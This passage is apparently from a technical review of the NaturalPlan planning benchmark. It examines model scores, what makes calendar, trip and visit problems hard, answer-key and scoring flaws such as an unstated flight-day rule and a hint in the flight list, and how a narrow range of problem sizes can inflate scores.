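| GPT-4o | self-checking and code | Srivastava and colleagues | full tasks | 81.1% | – | 14.73% |
| GPT-5 | search and answer key | Ng and colleagues | about 100 | – | 95% | – |
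| GPT-5-mini | planning software | La Malfa and colleagues | 3 runs of 50 | 93.3% | 53.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | planning software | La Malfa and colleagues | 3 runs of 50 | 85.3% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | planning software | La Malfa and colleagues | 3 runs of 50 | 93.0% | 84.0% | 98.0% |

### Can a benchmark be saturated if GPT-5.4 scores 5.3%?

La Malfa and colleagues say their planning software didn't improve the strongest models partly because NaturalPlan is saturated. This is plausible for Gemini 3 Flash on trip planning, where it already scores 98.4% and has almost no room to improve. But saturation can't explain the result for GPT-5.4 on the same task, because that model had almost 95 points to gain and still did slightly worse with the software than without it.

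The trip task also doesn't fit Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash are 93 points apart. On visits, the two models' scores are too close to separate, but both are about 15 points short of the maximum. Work meetings come nearest to saturation, but the models still differ by 10 points. Calculating Akhtar and colleagues' index properly would require scores from the five best models, and La Malfa and colleagues tested only four on NaturalPlan.

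In a narrower sense, a benchmark is saturated when at least one model solves nearly all of it without help. NaturalPlan's trip tasks meet this definition, and its work-meeting tasks roughly do. The trip tasks can therefore no longer show whether a new model plans better than Gemini 3 Flash, though they can still reveal a problem in a model, as they do for GPT-5.4.

The difficulty of planning long trips probably doesn't explain that problem. Three-city trips make up an eighth of the benchmark, so a model that solved all of them and no others would score 12.5%. If the sample had the usual mix of sizes, GPT-5.4 failed more than half of the trips even when they had only three cities. Yet it solved 85.3% of the visiting problems, which also require putting stops in a workable order. GPT-4 solved 31.1% of the trips in 2024. La Malfa and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's newer models count travel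 days differently from the answer key.

If they are right, the 5.3% figure is very weak evidence about planning, and the trip task might turn out to be saturated once everyone counts days the same way. An easy test would be to state the rule in the prompt and run GPT-5.4 again.

### Newer and smaller models

Scores for models released later in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, do not seem to have been published. The most recent scores available for leading models are those for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the best models can probably do better now.

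Small models still score far below the maximum on NaturalPlan. Ge and Guo (2026), in *Roles with Rails*, pooled the three tasks and counted only fully correct answers. GPT-4o-mini solved 22.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 31.0% and Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, 13.8%. Their system, in which several copies of a model take on different roles, raised Flash-Lite's score to 56.8%.

Some papers now use NaturalPlan's problems to study something other than planning ability. *Object Aligner* (2026) uses the trip-planning problems to test a way of improving prompts. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) examines which answer a model gives when several are correct. Hou and Tang tested six open-weight models on puzzles and on planning tasks that include calendar scheduling and trip planning, and found that each model tends to give the same answer repeatedly. On calendar problems, that answer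 is usually the earliest possible time.

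## Which instance parameters make a scheduling problem hard?

NaturalPlan's calendar problems vary mainly in the number of people and the number of days. Neither makes a problem much harder, which helps explain why models passed 90% on this task long before they did on trip planning. The number of possible plans grows far faster in the trip and visiting problems than in the calendar ones. But size alone doesn't predict difficulty well, because a large problem can be easy if its constraints leave very few options or very many.

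### One meeting, sixteen starting times

The half-hour meeting of Gerald and Melissa, the example from Zheng and colleagues, can start at 16 different times:

| Start | Gerald | Melissa | Both free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | free | busy | no |
| 9:30 | free | free | **yes** |
| 10:00 | free | busy | no |
| 10:30 | busy | busy | no |
| 11:00 | free | free | **yes** |
| 11:30 | free | free | **yes** |
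| 12:00 | busy | free | no |
| 12:30 | busy | busy | no |
| 13:00 | busy | busy | no |
| 13:30 | busy | busy | no |
| 14:00 | free | busy | no |
| 14:30 | busy | busy | no |
| 15:00 | free | busy | no |
| 15:30 | free | busy | no |
| 16:00 | free | free | **yes** |
| 16:30 | free | free | **yes** |

Anyone looking for the earliest of the five times that work can stop at the second row.

Melissa's calendar rules out ten of the 16 times. Gerald's rules out only one more, 12:00, because Melissa is already busy during his other appointments. Each additional person adds a calendar to read and might rule out more times, but can't increase the number to consider.

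Extra days do add times, 16 for each day. If one check means comparing one starting time with one person's calendar, a half-hour meeting needs at most

checks = 16 × people × days

That comes to 32 checks for Gerald and Melissa, 112 for seven people on one day, and 160 for two people over five days. The last two are the largest problems in NaturalPlan's calendar task. The task doesn't combine seven people with five days, but that would need only 560 checks. Scheduling a meeting of 100 people within 250 working days would need 400,000, which a computer can do in well under a second. And if the group wants the earliest possible time, Tuesday needs checking only when Monday has no free slot.

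Lee and colleagues left the calendar task out of their experiments because a program that can check a time for a single meeting can also find one, by checking every starting time. They point out that in general, a program that can check a plan can't necessarily find one.

A language model without a program has to work through the checks in text, so longer problems give it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each check right 99.5% of the time and any mistake spoils the answer. It would solve 85% of problems with 32 checks and 45% of problems with 160. At 99.95% accuracy per check, it would solve 98% and 92%. Assuming that every mistake spoils the answer is too harsh, since many would do no harm, but the example shows how a small gain in reliability could take a model from the calendar scores of early 2024 to those of o1-mini without any new ability to search.

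### Taking the earliest free slot

Hou and Tang wrote programs that use a very simple rule called first-fit, which takes the earliest time that meets every stated condition. This rule gave the published answer in 934 of the 1,000 calendar problems. In the other 66, the published answer may be a later time, or the program that converts the text into calendars may have misread something.

First-fit can match the answer key even when a problem doesn't ask for the earliest time. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, Harold is free all day, Patrick has six free half-hours, and the prompt asks only for a time that works for everyone. The published answer is 9:30, the first of the six.

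The language models in Hou and Tang's tests usually picked the earliest time too, even when the request for it had been deleted from the problem. All but the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, chose it 19 to 54 percentage points more often than chance. A model with this tendency can match the published answer even if it overlooks the request for an early meeting.

First-fit's 93.4% is also very close to the best language model scores on this task. This could be a coincidence, or the models and first-fit may miss the same problems, which would suggest errors in the answer key. Comparing the misses one by one would help tell which.

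### Trips and visits

A traveller can visit ten cities in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, and an eleventh city would multiply that number by eleven. A day of visits allows even more plans, because the visitor can also leave people out. With ten friends, the number of ways to choose some of them and put them in order is

10!/10! + 10!/9! + 10!/8! + … + 10!/0! = 9,864,101

where the first term is the plan of seeing nobody. NaturalPlan's three tasks therefore differ enormously in how many candidates a solver might have to consider:

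| Task | Smallest problems | Largest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hour work meetings | 16 starting times | 80 starting times |
| Trips | 6 orders of cities | 3,628,800 orders |
| Visits | 2 plans | 9,864,101 plans |

A good method skips most of these because a missing flight rules out many trips at once. If ten cities each had two-way flights to only three others, a traveller could start in any of the ten and choose among three for the second. Each later step would offer at most two choices, because one of the three flights leads back to the city the traveller just left. This makes at most 10 × 3 × 2⁸ = 7,680 routes, and many of those would reach a dead end early.

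Fixed dates rule out more. Each stay has a set length and each travel day counts for both cities, so the day of arrival in a city depends only on which cities came before it, whatever their order:

arrival day = 1 + the sum of (length of stay − 1) over the cities already visited

In the 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik, the traveller has to arrive in Bucharest on day 10, so the earlier stays, each counted as one day less than its length, must add up to nine. London's four days count as three and Reykjavik's seven count as six, so both cities must come before Bucharest.

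The same formula makes dynamic programming possible, which solves each smaller problem once and stores the result. Suppose two partial trips have covered the same cities in different orders and ended in the same city. Both arrive there on the same day with the same cities left to visit, so a program needs to work out the rest only once. For ten cities, there are 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 combinations of cities visited and current city, and at most 23,040 onward flights to test. Hou and Tang used this method alongside a depth-first search, which extends a route one city at a time and backs up when it gets stuck. They required the two programs to agree on every valid itinerary.

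A similar shortcut works for visits. For each set of friends already met and each current location, the program stores the earliest time the visitor could finish. It can discard slower ways of meeting the same people, because a visitor who finishes early can always wait.

Even with a clever method, the largest trips take up to 23,040 steps and the largest calendar problems up to 160. The actual number depends on how many possibilities the conditions rule out. This gap fits the order in which scores rose, but it doesn't predict which task a given model will do worst on. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, solves more of the trips than of the calendar problems.

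### Constraint tightness

Constraint tightness is how much a problem's conditions restrict the available choices. In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor studied how it affects NP-complete problems, which no known method solves quickly in every case. They wanted to know why so many randomly generated examples of these problems were nevertheless easy.

One of their test problems was to find a Hamilton circuit, a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once. This is similar to ordering the cities on a trip so that flights connect them, although a trip has dates and doesn't need to return to its starting point. They generated random networks with different numbers of points and links, and ran a search that extended a route step by step and backed up at dead ends.

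With few links, the search quickly hit dead ends and ruled out a circuit, while with many links it soon found one of the many circuits. The search took longest in between, around the point where the chance that a random network contains a circuit jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Networks there contain many routes that almost work, and the search often fails only near the end of a route. In theory, the jump occurs at an average of about ln N + ln ln N links per point for N points. For ten points that gives 3.1, though the formula is only rough for such a small network.

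Cheeseman and colleagues found the same pattern in graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours. Timetabling is a practical case: events are points, time slots are colours, and a link joins two events that can't take place at once. Earlier researchers had reported that colouring was almost always easy. Cheeseman and colleagues attributed this to the random examples those researchers used, most of which missed the hard region once simple rules had removed the trivial parts. Cheeseman's group had also carefully built "hard" examples by hand, and the same rules made every one of them easy. People who design test problems can evidently be quite wrong about which ones are hard.

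*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) reached a similar conclusion about Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that make every clause hold, or determine that none exist. Random SAT problems often looked surprisingly easy, but the right distribution and parameter values produced hard ones.

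Random satisfiability problems with three variables per clause are hardest when they have about 4.26 clauses per variable. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, illustrate this with a standard solver and problems of 75 variables. The number of choices the solver made peaked near that ratio, at around 320 clauses. The number of variables was fixed, so it can't explain the peak.

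Size, meaning the number of objects such as blocks to stack, still affects difficulty. Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues (2025) write in *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity*, "The bigger the size, the harder the planning problem." In one of their experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro saw random examples with three to seven blocks and was then tested on problems with 8 to 20. It solved none at some of the larger sizes, including 16 and 19.

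But the same paper also gives an example of why size alone doesn't determine difficulty. In a pile of 100 blocks, a request to move the top block and a request to move the bottom one may differ by a single word. Moving the top block to the table takes two actions, while just reaching the bottom block takes 198, because you have to lift and put down each of the 99 blocks above it.

A problem's size also affects its difficulty. Cheeseman and colleagues found that some Hamilton-circuit problems well away from the hard region still took exponentially longer to solve as the networks grew. Tightness helps determine whether a larger problem is much harder than a small one.

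### Why tightness doesn't matter for a single meeting

Calendar problems become much tighter as more people join. Suppose half the people have six free half-hours, like Melissa, and the other half have ten, like Gerald. If their appointments fall independently, the expected number of half-hours when everyone is free is 3.8 for two people, 0.9 for four and 0.2 for six. Most groups of six would have no common slot, but NaturalPlan includes only solvable problems.

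The larger groups therefore pass through the range where other problems become hard, but scheduling a single meeting stays easy because it requires only one decision. Search is difficult when a program discovers much later that an early decision ruled out something else. Here the program checks the same 16 starting times regardless of whether five of them work or only one.

Tightness should matter for trip planning, which involves many decisions, but it isn't clear how tight NaturalPlan's trips are in this sense. A problem with only one solution may have thousands of near misses, or its constraints may rule out the wrong routes at the first or second city.

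Hou and Tang's experiments hint that the trips are tightly constrained. To create trips with several answers, they removed one date condition from problems with a unique solution and kept those that then had two to six valid itineraries. In those problems, the flights, lengths of stay and remaining dates still ruled out almost every order of cities. For a ten-city trip, at most six of the 3.6 million orders would have been valid. But Hou and Tang selected these problems for having few solutions, so these problems may not be typical. Someone could measure the tightness of all 1,600 trips by running a simple search on each and counting how often it backtracks.

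### Do language models find the same problems hard?

The peak in difficulty was found in search programs. Language models may not work the same way, and the evidence so far suggests that tightness poorly predicts their mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues gave language models 320 random formulas at each of five ratios of clauses to variables. They asked the models whether each formula was satisfiable, how many choices they made and how many times they backtracked. The reported counts did not peak at the same ratio as the solver's. This is weak evidence because a model's reported counts don't measure its work, and the paper itself treats them largely as a by-product of the generated text. Many models also tended to call every formula satisfiable, so their accuracy depended partly on how many formulas were.

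To get around this, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model classified both correctly. GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model did very well with two variables per clause, even on formulas with more than 50 variables, but with three per clause, models struggled once a formula had more than about 25 variables. The number of variables per clause seems to matter at least as much as the total number. This matches the theory, since fast methods exist for formulas with two variables per clause but none are known for those with three.

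*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) compares models and solvers more directly, using two families of unsatisfiable formulas with almost the same ratio of clauses to variables. One family is much harder to refute, and at the largest size a standard solver ran into 51 times as many dead ends on it. If models found the same formulas hard that solvers do, they should have done better on the easier family. Llama 3.3 did 20 percentage points better on it and Mistral Large 3 did 17 points better, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. Over all three models the difference was 1.7 points, which chance could easily explain.

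Renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses had a much larger effect, even though this leaves a formula's logic unchanged. Verma did this to five formulas that Llama 3.3 had classified correctly in their usual form, and the model got only 6.7% of the altered versions right.

Verma's result has limits. The models only had to answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", so a guess could count as a success, and they worked on smaller formulas, where the gap in the solver's effort was narrower. A reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, gave no usable verdict on 78% of the problems, and Verma left it out of the main comparison. A model that searches through the options might follow the solver's pattern more closely. For now, we can't assume that a generator tuned to make problems hard for solvers will also make them hard for language models.

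### Accuracy by number of constraints

The number of conditions in a problem is another possible measure of difficulty. Amonkar, Le Bras and Zhang (2025), in *Natural Language Planning via Coding and Inference Scaling*, counted the conditions in 100 randomly chosen problems from each NaturalPlan task. They wrote some examples by hand, had GPT-4.1 list the conditions for the rest, and checked ten lists per task, all of which were correct. They then sorted each task's problems by number of conditions into five equal groups.

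DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason, and DeepSeek-R1, which was, both became clearly less accurate as the number of conditions grew. R1 solved every calendar problem, so its decline must have come from the trip and visit problems. When the models wrote Python programs instead of plans, adding conditions lowered accuracy less on calendars and trips, but accuracy on visits still fell sharply.

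Amonkar and colleagues acknowledge that the number of conditions doesn't correspond to the number of candidate solutions, which they describe as constant in the calendar task. That is true of half-hour meetings on a single day, which always have 16 possible starting times.

The number of conditions also depends on how a calendar divides up the same busy hours. Gerald's appointment from 12:00 to 14:00 is one condition. Four half-hour appointments spread over the day would be four conditions, but would rule out the same number of starting times. The second calendar takes longer to read without making the search any larger. In trip planning, an extra date adds a condition and can shorten the search, because it excludes some orders of cities. But larger trips also have more conditions, since every city comes with a length of stay. The decline that Amonkar and colleagues found could therefore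 come from longer prompts, larger searches or both. Separating these causes would require a generator that varies the number of conditions while keeping the number of cities fixed.

### How to make calendar scheduling hard

The most effective change would be to schedule several meetings that share people. Suppose Melissa also has to meet a colleague who is free only from 9:30 to 10:00. First-fit would give that slot to Gerald, leaving no time for the colleague. Moving Gerald to 11:00 would solve this, but first-fit never changes an earlier assignment.

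Five half-hour meetings over five days, with 80 possible starting times each, can be arranged in 80⁵, or about 3.3 billion, combinations. But the number of meetings doesn't determine difficulty by itself, because five meetings with no attendees in common are five separate easy problems. Meetings that share attendees form a graph-colouring problem, in which each meeting is a point, each time slot is a colour, and a link joins any two meetings with an attendee in common. Almost any timetable works when there are few links, and none works when there are too many. For random problems with three colours, after simplification, Cheeseman and colleagues found the hard region near 5.4 links per point. A generator for timetables with three time slots could aim for that range.

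Zhang and colleagues list course timetabling and employee shift scheduling among the problems that reduce to 2-SAT, an easy kind of SAT, when every condition concerns only two events. This holds if each event has just two possible times. With three or more, timetabling is NP-complete even if the only conditions are that certain pairs of events can't overlap.

Shared rooms would add conditions that involve more than two meetings. If an office has two rooms, no three meetings can take place at once. Zhang and colleagues give this kind of limit, at most two of three tasks at a time, as an example of scheduling that is no easier than three-variable SAT. But a room adds very little when there is only one meeting to schedule, because a particular room is one more calendar to check and a choice of four rooms means checking four.

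Penalties for moving existing appointments would also have to link several decisions to make the problem hard. If cancelling each appointment carried a fixed penalty, a program could add up the penalties for each of the 16 starting times and choose the time with the lowest total. The problem gets harder when a cancelled appointment needs a new time that suits everyone who was due to attend, because rescheduling it may displace other appointments. The planner then has to compare whole chains of moves and show that none has a lower total penalty than the one it chose.

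Some newer tests include features of this kind. A generator should vary the number of meetings, the number of shared attendees and the fullness of the calendars separately, so that researchers can tell which one causes a drop in scores. If all three are drawn at random from wide ranges, most of the problems could easily be loose, and a model might score well on a test that looks large and complicated.

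## Do scoring rules and data flaws distort the scores?

Flaws in NaturalPlan both lower and raise scores. Its answer key rejects some correct meeting times, and its trip prompts omit a rule that a model may need to avoid failing almost every trip. But the trip prompts also reveal part of the answer, and some scoring methods may be too lenient.

### Several right answers, one answer key

Zheng and colleagues scored answers by exact match, which is fair only if each problem has a single solution. The problem of scheduling Harold and Patrick's meeting has six solutions, but the answer key gives only 9:30. A model that proposed 10:00 would be correct but marked wrong.

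Amonkar and colleagues noticed such problems when they inspected the data. They concluded that comparing answers with the key was unfair, and instead checked whether each answer met the problem's constraints. Scored this way, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, solved all 100 calendar problems in the sample. A model with that score very probably has a true solve rate of at least 97%. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, reached only 93.0% when its answers had to match the key.

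In the RunAgent paper, Srivastava and colleagues read the 188 calendar answers that their scoring had marked wrong and found that 51 were correct. Counting these raises RunAgent's score from 81.1% to 86.2%, so more than a quarter of its apparent mistakes were scoring errors. A flawless scheduler that chose a valid time other than the answer key's on those 51 problems would score 94.9%.

More than 51 problems probably have several correct answers. The researchers reread only the answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any such problem on which RunAgent happened to match the key. Their correction could only raise the score, because any wrong answers that had been marked correct stayed that way.

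Scoring errors can also make problem size seem to matter less than it does. RunAgent's score dipped on the 100 problems with two people and one day, which should be the easiest, and Srivastava and colleagues attribute the dip to multiple valid answers. A graph of scores by number of people would therefore start too low and understate the decline.

Constraint checks can instead be too lenient. Amonkar and colleagues' published list of conditions for the calendar task includes busy times and meeting length, but not the request for the earliest possible slot. For the task of visiting friends, it includes places, hours, driving times and minimum durations, but not the goal of seeing as many friends as possible. If their program checks only the listed conditions, a model could ignore the request for the earliest slot and still pass. The perfect calendar scores are therefore good evidence that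 the two models can find a free slot, but weaker evidence that they follow the whole request.

Some trips may have several valid answers too. Hou and Tang excluded trips whose reference itinerary was not the only solution before building their own trip problems, but they don't say how many they found.

### Rules missing from the trip prompts

A bigger flaw in the trip problems is that the prompts don't say that a flight day counts for both cities. The 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik is possible only under this rule. But someone who leaves Reykjavik on the evening of day 7 could reasonably count that day for Reykjavik alone, and the trip would then take 16 days:

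| City | Requested stay | Flight day counts for both cities | Flight day counts only for the city of departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik | 7 days | days 1–7 | days 1–7 |
| London | 4 days | days 7–10 | days 8–11 |
| Bucharest | 5 days | days 10–14 | days 12–16 |

The flight to Bucharest leaves on day 10 under the first rule and on day 11 under the second. Exact-match scoring therefore marks the second plan wrong, even though the cities are in the right order and each stay has the requested length.

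Under the second rule, the first flight leaves on the right day, the second leaves one day late, the third two days late, and so on. Every trip in NaturalPlan has at least three cities and therefore at least two flights, so a model that always counted this way would score 0%, however good it was at finding routes.

GPT-4o seems to have made this mistake in 2024, in one of the failed plans that Zheng and colleagues printed. The task was an eight-day trip with four days in Berlin, three in Munich and three in Dubrovnik. The reference plan has flights on days 4 and 6. GPT-4o put the cities in the right order but flew on days 4 and 7 and ended the trip on day 10. Counting each flight day only for the departure city gives exactly those dates. The prompt had included five solved examples that counted each flight day for both cities.

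A careful solver can infer the intended rule from the totals, but it could also conclude that the request is impossible, or shorten one of the stays. A person planning a real holiday might prefer the model to ask what they meant.

According to Hou and Tang, the scoring also requires a stay to cover the whole period given for an event. A traveller who wants to see a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14 would probably be happy with any one of those days, but the scoring requires all five. Both readings lead to the same route in this example, but on other trips the looser one might allow a second route, which exact match would reject.

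When Hou and Tang gave models the trip prompts as written, no model produced a valid itinerary. When they then stated every rule in the prompt, 89% of the answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, were valid, as were 58% of those from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. These problems were easier than the originals in one respect, since each had two to six valid itineraries instead of one.

Stating the rules doesn't give away the answer. In a pilot that stated them, only 0.8% of the answers from Qwen3-1.7B were valid, and only 3.9% of those from Olmo 3.1 32B, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the invalid answers left out a city or repeated one.

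A prompt can also reveal the counting rule by accident. Amonkar and colleagues ended their prompt with a sample answer to show the format. It listed Reykjavik for days 1 to 2 and Stockholm for days 2 to 4, so day 2 counted toward both cities. This gave the models a clue that was missing from the original problem text, which makes the trip results hard to compare with those of other papers.

### A hint in the flight list

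The trip prompts list two-way flights as pairs of cities. Hou and Tang found that the first city in each pair always comes before the second in the reference itinerary. In the example above, the prompt lists direct flights for "London and Bucharest, Reykjavik and London". If you read each "and" as "then", you get the correct route from Reykjavik to London to Bucharest.

This hint is enough to solve any trip whose flights are all two-way. The starting city is the only one that never comes second in a pair. If you cross out its pairs, the next city is the only one left that never comes second, and repeating this step gives the whole route. The lengths of the stays then give the flight days. Even a ten-city trip, with 3.6 million possible orders, can be solved without searching through them or using the dated events.

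Hou and Tang tested whether the hint affects models, using 48 problems that each had two to six valid itineraries. They collected 32 answers per problem with the original order of each pair and 32 with a random order. The original order raised the share of answers that gave the reference itinerary by 11.8 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 9.9 for gpt-oss-120b and 10.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. None of the models came close to using the hint fully.

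These figures measure how often the hint moved models from one valid route to another, or from an invalid answer to the reference, but not how much it raises scores on the original problems. Those problems have only one valid route, so the hint could help a model that would otherwise miss it, but a model that searches thoroughly would find it anyway. The most useful score to check would be Gemini 3 Flash's 98.4% on trips, by running the model again with the cities in each pair shuffled.

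### Counting visits

Exact-match scoring would be especially harsh on plans for visiting friends. In the San Francisco example, it would reject the plan to meet John and Andrew, even though that plan is as good as the reference plan.

Ng and colleagues, citing NaturalPlan's public scoring code, describe a different rule in which the metric checks only whether an answer has the right number of valid meetings. Under this rule, a plan to meet John and Andrew would be correct. This conflicts with the NaturalPlan paper, in which Zheng and colleagues report exact match for all three tasks.

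How lenient the count is depends on what makes a meeting valid. If the scoring program checks that each friend is there at the time, that the visitor can drive there in time, and that the visit lasts long enough, then counting meetings is the right way to score the task, since the aim is to see as many friends as possible. If the program accepts whatever meetings a model lists, an impossible schedule could pass. The word "valid" suggests that the program does check, in which case the count mostly corrects a fault of exact match.

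Even if the scorer counts visits correctly, it could reject a better plan by requiring an exact match with the reference. If the reference plan includes six friends and a model finds a way to see seven, the model's plan fails. A safer rule would accept any workable plan with at least as many visits as the reference.

### Language models as judges

La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini decide whether each plan matched the reference plan, both written in ordinary language. Such a judge can accept a correct answer in an unexpected format. By contrast, the program Zheng and colleagues used to score trip plans searches for the word "Day", a number, and then "from" one city "to" another, so a model tested without solved examples of this format could lose points for its wording.

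Such losses can be large. When Hou and Tang scored a set of logic puzzles, their first program rejected many complete answers because of spelling or layout. Rescoring the same answers with a more tolerant program raised the share of valid answers by 8 to 22 percentage points in most conditions, and by 39 points or more in some.

But language-model judges are inconsistent. When GPT-5-mini judged the same GPT-5.4 answers repeatedly, the score varied by an average of 6.8 points across seven tasks from NaturalPlan and PlanBench. The visits task varied most, by 12 points, so GPT-5.4's four-point drop on that task with planning software is almost no evidence of whether the software hurt its performance.

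La Malfa and colleagues also warn that a judge may fail to recognise a correct solution if it can't solve the problem itself. GPT-5-mini solved only 24% of the visiting problems. To check a trip, it only has to compare the plan with the single correct one, but to check a day of visits, it may have to work out whether a different plan is equally good, which is nearly as hard as making one. This could explain why its verdicts on trips varied by only 2 points. Another reason is that GPT-5.4 got almost every trip wrong, which left little room for disagreement.

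A judge that compares answers with the key also repeats the key's mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues used a language model to check whether calendar answers were equivalent to the reference, and it still marked the 51 correct answers wrong. Asking the tested model for an answer in a fixed format and having a program check it against every condition would be more reliable. La Malfa and colleagues also suggest formatted answers, but would check them against the reference.

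### Why did GPT-5.4 solve so few trips?

On the same tests, GPT-5.4 solved 5.3% of the trips and Gemini 3 Flash solved 98.4%. The unstated rule about flight days probably explains most of this gap, but this is an inference because La Malfa and colleagues don't break down GPT-5.4's mistakes by type.

They inspected trip answers by hand and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count a flight day only toward the stay in the departure city. GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer and may well do the same. If it always did, it would score 0%, so its score of 5.3% is consistent with nearly always counting this way. The difficulty of long trips doesn't explain the score well, because GPT-5.4 apparently failed most of the short ones too.

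The results with planning software also suggest that the day-counting rule caused errors. When a conventional solver searched for the plan, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on three of the four PlanBench tasks and 90% on the other, but only 3.3% on trips. The solver should have helped a lot if GPT-5.4 had understood the trips but struggled to search through the routes. If GPT-5.4 misunderstood how to count days, it would have given the solver the wrong problem, though other translation errors could have had the same effect.

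The judge, GPT-5-mini, is unlikely to be distorting the scores. Its verdicts on GPT-5.4's trip plans barely changed when it graded them again, and it accepted nearly all of Gemini's answers.

Some evidence supports a different explanation. Most of the failed GPT-4o trips that Zheng and colleagues examined used flights that did not exist, and GPT-5.4 might make the same mistake. But GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model, and it does well on visits.

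The missing rule only partly excuses GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Flash evidently found or guessed the intended way of counting, and noticing that 16 days of stays must fit into 14 is part of understanding the request. But Gemini may also have had an advantage unrelated to reasoning. NaturalPlan's problems and answers have been public since 2024, so Gemini's training data could have included them, and it may have used the order of cities in the flight list.

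Researchers could test this explanation on GPT-5.4's existing answers. If the counting rule explains the failures, many of the failed trips should have the cities in the right order, with the second flight one day late and the third two days late. The pattern would be less clear if GPT-5.4 shortened some stays to fit the trip into the allowed number of days.

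## How does a narrow range of problems inflate an estimate of ability?

Even with a perfect answer key, a score on NaturalPlan's trips would measure performance only on trips of 3 to 10 cities. It is a misleading measure of how well a model plans trips in general, because models of very different ability can score almost the same on small problems.

### The score as a weighted average

When problems are grouped by size, the weighted average that makes up the overall score S becomes

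S = Σ w(n)·a(n)

where a(n) is the model's solve rate at size n and w(n) is that size's share of the problems. For NaturalPlan's trips, w(n) is 1/8 for each number of cities from 3 to 10 and zero for every other number, so any estimate of a(11) or a(20) has to come from an assumption about how accuracy changes as trips get longer.

An invented example shows how much the score can hide. Suppose accuracy falls along an S-shaped logistic curve:

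a(n) = 1 / (1 + e^((n − m)/2))

Here m is the midpoint, the number of cities at which a model solves half the problems. The 2 is the width of the curve, and a larger width would make the curve fall more gradually. The midpoint is 14 cities for model A and 30 for model B.

| Number of cities | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 88.1% | 100.0% |
| 14 | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 4.7% | 99.3% |
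| Average for 3 to 10 | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Average for 3 to 20 | 63.5% | 99.9% |

On NaturalPlan's range, A is only four points behind B. At 20 cities, A solves about 5% of the trips and B about 99%. If the test had covered 3 to 20 cities, A would have scored 63.5%.

We can't tell from a real score which curve a model follows. Gemini 3 Flash solved 98.4% of the trips in La Malfa and colleagues' tests. If its accuracy followed a logistic curve of width 2, its midpoint would be about 16 cities. But a model with a midpoint of 30 or 100 would get the same score if it made a few errors unrelated to the number of cities.

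### A benchmark that looked harder than it was

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on route-finding problems from a benchmark called NLGraph. Each problem lists the links in a network and asks whether they connect two of its points, like asking whether a traveller can get from one city to another on the available flights. On the hard problems, OpenAI's o3-mini gave a correct route 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%.

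These networks look large, with at least 26 points, but they contain so many links that most routes are very short. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps ahead a solver must search to know which link to take first. In one of their examples, the route goes from point 5 to point 6. Links lead from 5 to 3 and 4, from 3 to 6, and from 4 to 1. A solver must look two steps ahead to see that 3 is the right choice, so the lookahead is 2. In a simple chain of any length, the lookahead is 1 because there is never a choice. NLGraph's hard problems have an average lookahead of at most about 1.8.

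The researchers then built the Deep Reasoning Dataset, or DeepRD, which has 2,220 problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800. They varied the number of branches (links that leave the starting point) from 2 to 16, with ten examples for each combination. A separate set contains chains of 2 to 1,536 steps.

The problems come in two forms. In one, the model gets the network as pairs of numbers and must produce the whole route. In the other, each link becomes a fact with invented words, such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf", and the model must produce only the next step in a proof.

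Every model's accuracy dropped abruptly as the lookahead grew. When the reasoning models had to give the whole route, their accuracy fell at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, or at shorter ones with more branches, and then they solved no problems. The full o3 model, which the researchers could afford to test only on small subsets, solved 10% of the problems with two branches at lookaheads of 300 and 512, and none with more branches.

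Accuracy on the proofs collapsed much earlier, at lookaheads of about 16 to 32. It then levelled off near 50% with two branches and 25% with four, the accuracy of random guessing. On a benchmark made up only of two-branch proofs, the models would have scored about 50% on problems they could no longer solve.

Part of the difficulty was finding the right link in a long list. Models also failed on long chains, which offer no choice of route, but did almost perfectly when the links were listed in route order. The researchers read 20 attempts in which R1 wrongly reported that no route existed, and in 15 of them it had overlooked a link that was in the prompt. The reasoning models rarely reached their output limits, so running out of space doesn't explain the drop.

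The models tested on DeepRD date from early 2025, and newer ones can very probably handle larger lookaheads. The lesson about benchmarks holds even if the drop in accuracy now occurs later. Scores of 96% and 99% on NLGraph did not reveal the drop, and the number of points in each network made the test look harder than it was.

### When a narrow range is enough

A test that covers only small problems may still cover most of the problems people have. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the lookahead between pairs of points in real networks, including knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), citation networks and biomedical networks. In one large knowledge graph and in a pool of 24 other datasets, a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile. A model that failed only above 100 would therefore fail on about 1% of such pairs.

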